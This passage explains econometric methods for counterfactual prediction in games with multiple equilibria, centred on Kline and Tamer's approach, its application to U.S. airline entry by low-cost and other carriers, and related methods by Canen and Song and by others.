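The collection $\{P_\theta(T(u)):\theta\in\Theta_I\}$ is the population version, which involves no sampling error. Kline and Tamer account for sampling error with a Bayesian posterior distribution for $\Theta_I$, which combines the data with prior beliefs. They draw many possible identified sets from this posterior and repeat the last step for each one.

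### What could happen and what must happen

Kline and Tamer illustrate the method with a two-firm market with two possible sets of payoffs. With payoffs $u'$, there are three equilibria: firm 1 enters alone, firm 2 enters alone, or both firms randomise. With payoffs $u''$, both firms enter. Suppose that each firm enters with probability 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium, and that $u''$ occurs in 30% of markets.

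Consider the property that at least one firm is certain to enter. It *could* hold in every market, because with $u'$ the firms may play one of the pure equilibria. It *must* hold in only 30% of markets, because with $u'$ they may also randomise. For any set $B$ of outcomes, the two probabilities are

$$\text{could: }P_\theta\big(T(u)\cap B\ne\emptyset\big),\qquad \text{must: }P_\theta\big(T(u)\subseteq B\big).$$

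The probability that at least one firm enters is between 82.5% and 100%. It is lowest when the firms randomise whenever the payoffs are $u'$. At least one firm then enters with probability 0.75 in those markets, so the lower bound is $0.7\times0.75+0.3=0.825$. This is far above the "must" probability of 30% because a firm often enters even when no firm is certain to. If the identified set allows the share of markets with $u''$ to be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the "must" probability falls to 20% and the lower bound on entry to 80%.

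Kline and Tamer prove that their set is sharp. An outcome distribution is possible if and only if, for some $\theta$ in $\Theta_I$, the probability it assigns to every closed and bounded set $K$ is at most $P_\theta(T(u)\cap K\ne\emptyset)$. Galichon and Henry use the same kind of inequalities to identify payoffs. The set is sharp relative to $\Theta_I$, so if the researcher starts with an identified set that is too large, the predictions will also be too wide.

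The theorem also assumes that the data affect the prediction only through $\Theta_I$. The range of 47% to 77% for the subsidy is sharp under this assumption, but assuming that selection depends only on net profits would narrow it to 61% to 63%.

### Posterior consistency

Equilibrium sets can jump when payoffs change slightly, but averaging over the shocks smooths out the jumps. In the entry game, the jumps occur only when a firm's cost lies on a border between the nine regions of the cost table. A small change in $d_1$ moves one border slightly and changes the equilibria in only a small share of markets.

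Kline and Tamer turn this into formal conditions. A solution must exist for all payoffs, and the solution map must be upper hemicontinuous. Lower hemicontinuity may fail only at payoffs that have probability zero at every parameter value. The payoff functions and the distribution of characteristics and shocks must also change continuously with the parameters. Under these and some further conditions, if the posterior for $\Theta_I$ concentrates on the true identified set as the sample grows, the posterior for the predictions concentrates on the true prediction set.

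The zero-probability condition rules out cases where nothing smooths the jumps. In the U-or-D game without shocks, $\delta=0$ puts the payoffs exactly at a jump, so the theorem does not apply. A prediction for one market with its shocks held fixed can have the same problem.

Consistency is weaker than frequentist coverage. It means the posterior eventually puts almost no probability on sets far from the true one, but it does not imply that a 95% credible set, which has 95% posterior probability, contains the true set in 95% of samples. Suppose the posterior for a bound is normal but half as wide as the sampling error justifies. It is still consistent, but its central 95% interval covers the true bound in only 67% of samples.

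Standard frequentist methods do not easily solve this problem. The prediction bounds, as functions of the parameters, can be flat in places and can rise and then fall, so their derivatives may be zero or may not exist. The delta method then fails, and Kline and Tamer point out that the projection method of Kaido, Molinari and Stoye also requires a nonzero derivative. A researcher who wants frequentist coverage could run the same calculations for every parameter value in a confidence region, instead of for posterior draws, and take the union of the results. This approach requires no derivatives.

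### Low-cost carriers and other airlines

Kline and Tamer apply their method to U.S. airline data from the last quarter of 2023. They treat low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as another, and define a market as a pair of airports. The predictions are for markets between the 25th and 50th percentiles of size. They consider removing each player in turn, or making its entry more profitable, for example through a subsidy. The increase in profit equals the largest estimated effect of being in an above-median market. The table shows the estimated ranges, as percentages of markets except in the last column.

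| Change | Nobody serves | Low-cost carriers serve | Other airlines serve | Average number of players serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.2–25.9 | 34.8–61.0 | 61.3–89.3 | 1.05–1.43 |
| Remove other airlines | 23.6–64.0 | 36.0–76.4 | 0 | 0.36–0.76 |
| Remove low-cost carriers | 9.3–34.7 | 0 | 65.3–90.7 | 0.65–0.91 |
| Subsidise low-cost carriers | 3.0–17.4 | 58.1–84.5 | 58.7–88.9 | 1.25–1.66 |
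| Subsidise other airlines | 1.4–12.1 | 33.3–60.6 | 85.9–98.2 | 1.24–1.55 |
| Observed | 16.1 | 43.5 | 79.9 | 1.23 |

Even with no change to the game, the predicted share of unserved markets ranges over almost 20 percentage points. Sampling error adds little to this range, since the 95% credible set is only slightly wider (5.4% to 26.1%). The range reflects partial identification of the payoffs as well as multiple equilibria. Removing the low-cost carriers leaves a single player and no strategic interaction, yet the prediction for the other airlines still ranges from 65% to 91% because their payoffs are only partially identified.

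Removing the other airlines would raise the share of unserved markets above the observed 16.1%, since the 95% credible set starts at 19.1%. The range for removing the low-cost carriers includes 16.1%, so their removal might not change the share. Subsidising the other airlines would reduce it to at most about 12%, but subsidising the low-cost carriers might not change it.

The evidence on profits is weaker. The upper end of the range for low-cost carriers' average profit is 79% of the upper end without the other airlines. For the other airlines, the corresponding figure is 95%. Kline and Tamer take this as some evidence that competition hurts low-cost carriers more, but the lower ends give nearly equal ratios, 90% and 89%. The two ends compared in each ratio may also come from different parameter values. Calculating the ratio at each parameter value and reporting its range would measure the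 effect of competition more directly.

The method can also describe how outcomes vary across markets. Profits are scaled so that low-cost carriers' highest possible average profit without the other airlines is 1. On this scale, low-cost carriers must earn at least 0.5 in 17.8% of markets and could do so in 48.0%. Once the posterior draws for the payoff parameters were available, all the calculations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

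### Correlated equilibrium as an outer set

The airline predictions use correlated equilibrium, although Kline and Tamer estimated the payoffs assuming pure Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each player privately, and nobody can gain by disobeying. If $s(a)$ is the probability of the action combination $a$, the condition is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}s(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le0$$

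for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$.

Because these inequalities are linear in $s$, the set of correlated equilibria is convex. It contains every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of them, so it allows for any selection rule. Linear programming finds the highest and lowest probabilities of an outcome without searching for individual equilibria.

Allowing players to randomise also ensures that an equilibrium exists. The changed game may have no pure equilibrium, even if the original game had one. Suppose three firms stand in a circle, and each finds entry profitable exactly when the next firm stays out. If firm 1 enters, firm 2 must stay out, so firm 3 must enter. But firm 3 enters only if firm 1 stays out, which is a contradiction. Assuming that firm 1 stays out leads to a contradiction in the same way.

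Bounds based on correlated equilibrium can be too wide if players actually play Nash equilibria. Consider an ambiguous market in the original entry game where both firms have costs of 0.6. A firm gains 0.2 if it enters alone and loses 0.2 if both enter. In the mixed Nash equilibrium each firm enters half the time, so nobody enters with probability 1/4, and no mixture of Nash equilibria gives a higher probability. A correlated equilibrium can raise this probability to 1/3 by recommending "firm 1 only", "firm 2 only" and "neither" with equal probability. The lower bound on the probability of at least one entrant then falls from 75% to 67%. In the airline application, however, the results were almost the same as with pure Nash equilibria.

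A correlated equilibrium may also be hard to interpret as behaviour, since the firms need some shared source of signals. Kline and Tamer see an advantage in using a broader solution concept for the changed game. Nash equilibrium may describe a market where firms have had years to adjust, but it may not describe their first reactions to a new policy.

### Methods that assume more about selection, or less about shocks

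Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, predict the effects of a policy without solving the game. They estimate the average action $m(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$ in markets with characteristics $x$. If a policy changes $X$ to $f(X)$, their prediction is the average of $m(f(X))$. For a subsidy, they use entry rates in markets that already have one to predict entry in newly subsidised markets.

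The prediction is correct if the policy changes only characteristics that all players observe, the new characteristics already occur in the data, and the characteristics are independent of the unobserved shocks. Suitable control variables can relax the independence condition. When there are several equilibria, Canen and Song add an invariance condition, which requires that if the policy leaves the possible equilibrium actions at a given payoff state unchanged, it also leaves their selection probabilities unchanged. This is weaker than assuming that selection depends only on net profits, because it compares subsidised markets only with other subsidised markets.

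If the policy moves some markets outside the range of the data, the method gives bounds for the probability of entry:

$$E\big[m(f(X))\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in\mathcal X\}\big]\ \le\ \text{prediction}\ \le\ E\big[m(f(X))\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in\mathcal X\}\big]+P\big(f(X)\notin\mathcal X\big),$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of characteristics that occur before the policy. If 10% of markets move outside it, the bounds are 10 percentage points apart. If no market has had a subsidy before, they run from 0 to 100%. The method also cannot predict the effects of a merger or a ban on some action, so it could not replace Kline and Tamer's analysis of removing a group of airlines.

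In simulations, Canen and Song changed the selection rule from an even split to one that always favoured firm 1. The true entry rate could then fall outside the bounds, but only slightly when the policy change was small. They also tested their method on the repeal of the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field until 2014. Ciliberto and Tamer had used their entry model to predict the effects of repeal and reported the highest possible entry probabilities. Canen and Song's predictions from data before the repeal performed well for Southwest and United.

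Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, study how to make a prediction when a decision requires a single number. They derive sharp bounds for games with pure Nash equilibria, then compare ways of choosing a point within them, including the midpoint and the maximum-entropy prediction, which spreads probability as evenly as the restrictions allow. They prefer maximum entropy as "the least of several evils". When it is ambiguous which firm will enter a market and there is no other information, maximum entropy gives each firm a probability of one half. A confidence interval around such a prediction would reflect sampling error but not the possibility that firms select equilibria differently.

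Gu, Russell and Stringham, in *Counterfactual Identification and Latent Space Enumeration in Discrete Outcome Models*, drop the assumption that the shocks follow a known type of distribution. They show that if the observed characteristics are discrete, a finite list of regions can replace the continuous space of shocks without losing any information for identification. Only the probability of each region then matters, and linear programs give bounds on certain counterfactual quantities. Researchers can add assumptions, such as restrictions on selection, as further constraints. Kline and Tamer say that this method covers averages and other linear functions of players' actions, whereas their own also covers profits and welfare.

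Predictions can also use what happened in the same market before the change. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) defines the set of possible new outcomes as a function of the market's original data and shocks. In the subsidy example, if both firms entered a market before the subsidy, each firm's cost was below its duopoly revenue. The subsidy makes entry more profitable, so both firms will enter again if their costs stay the same. In markets where only one firm entered, the second firm may join it, but the original data do not show how close its cost was to its duopoly revenue.
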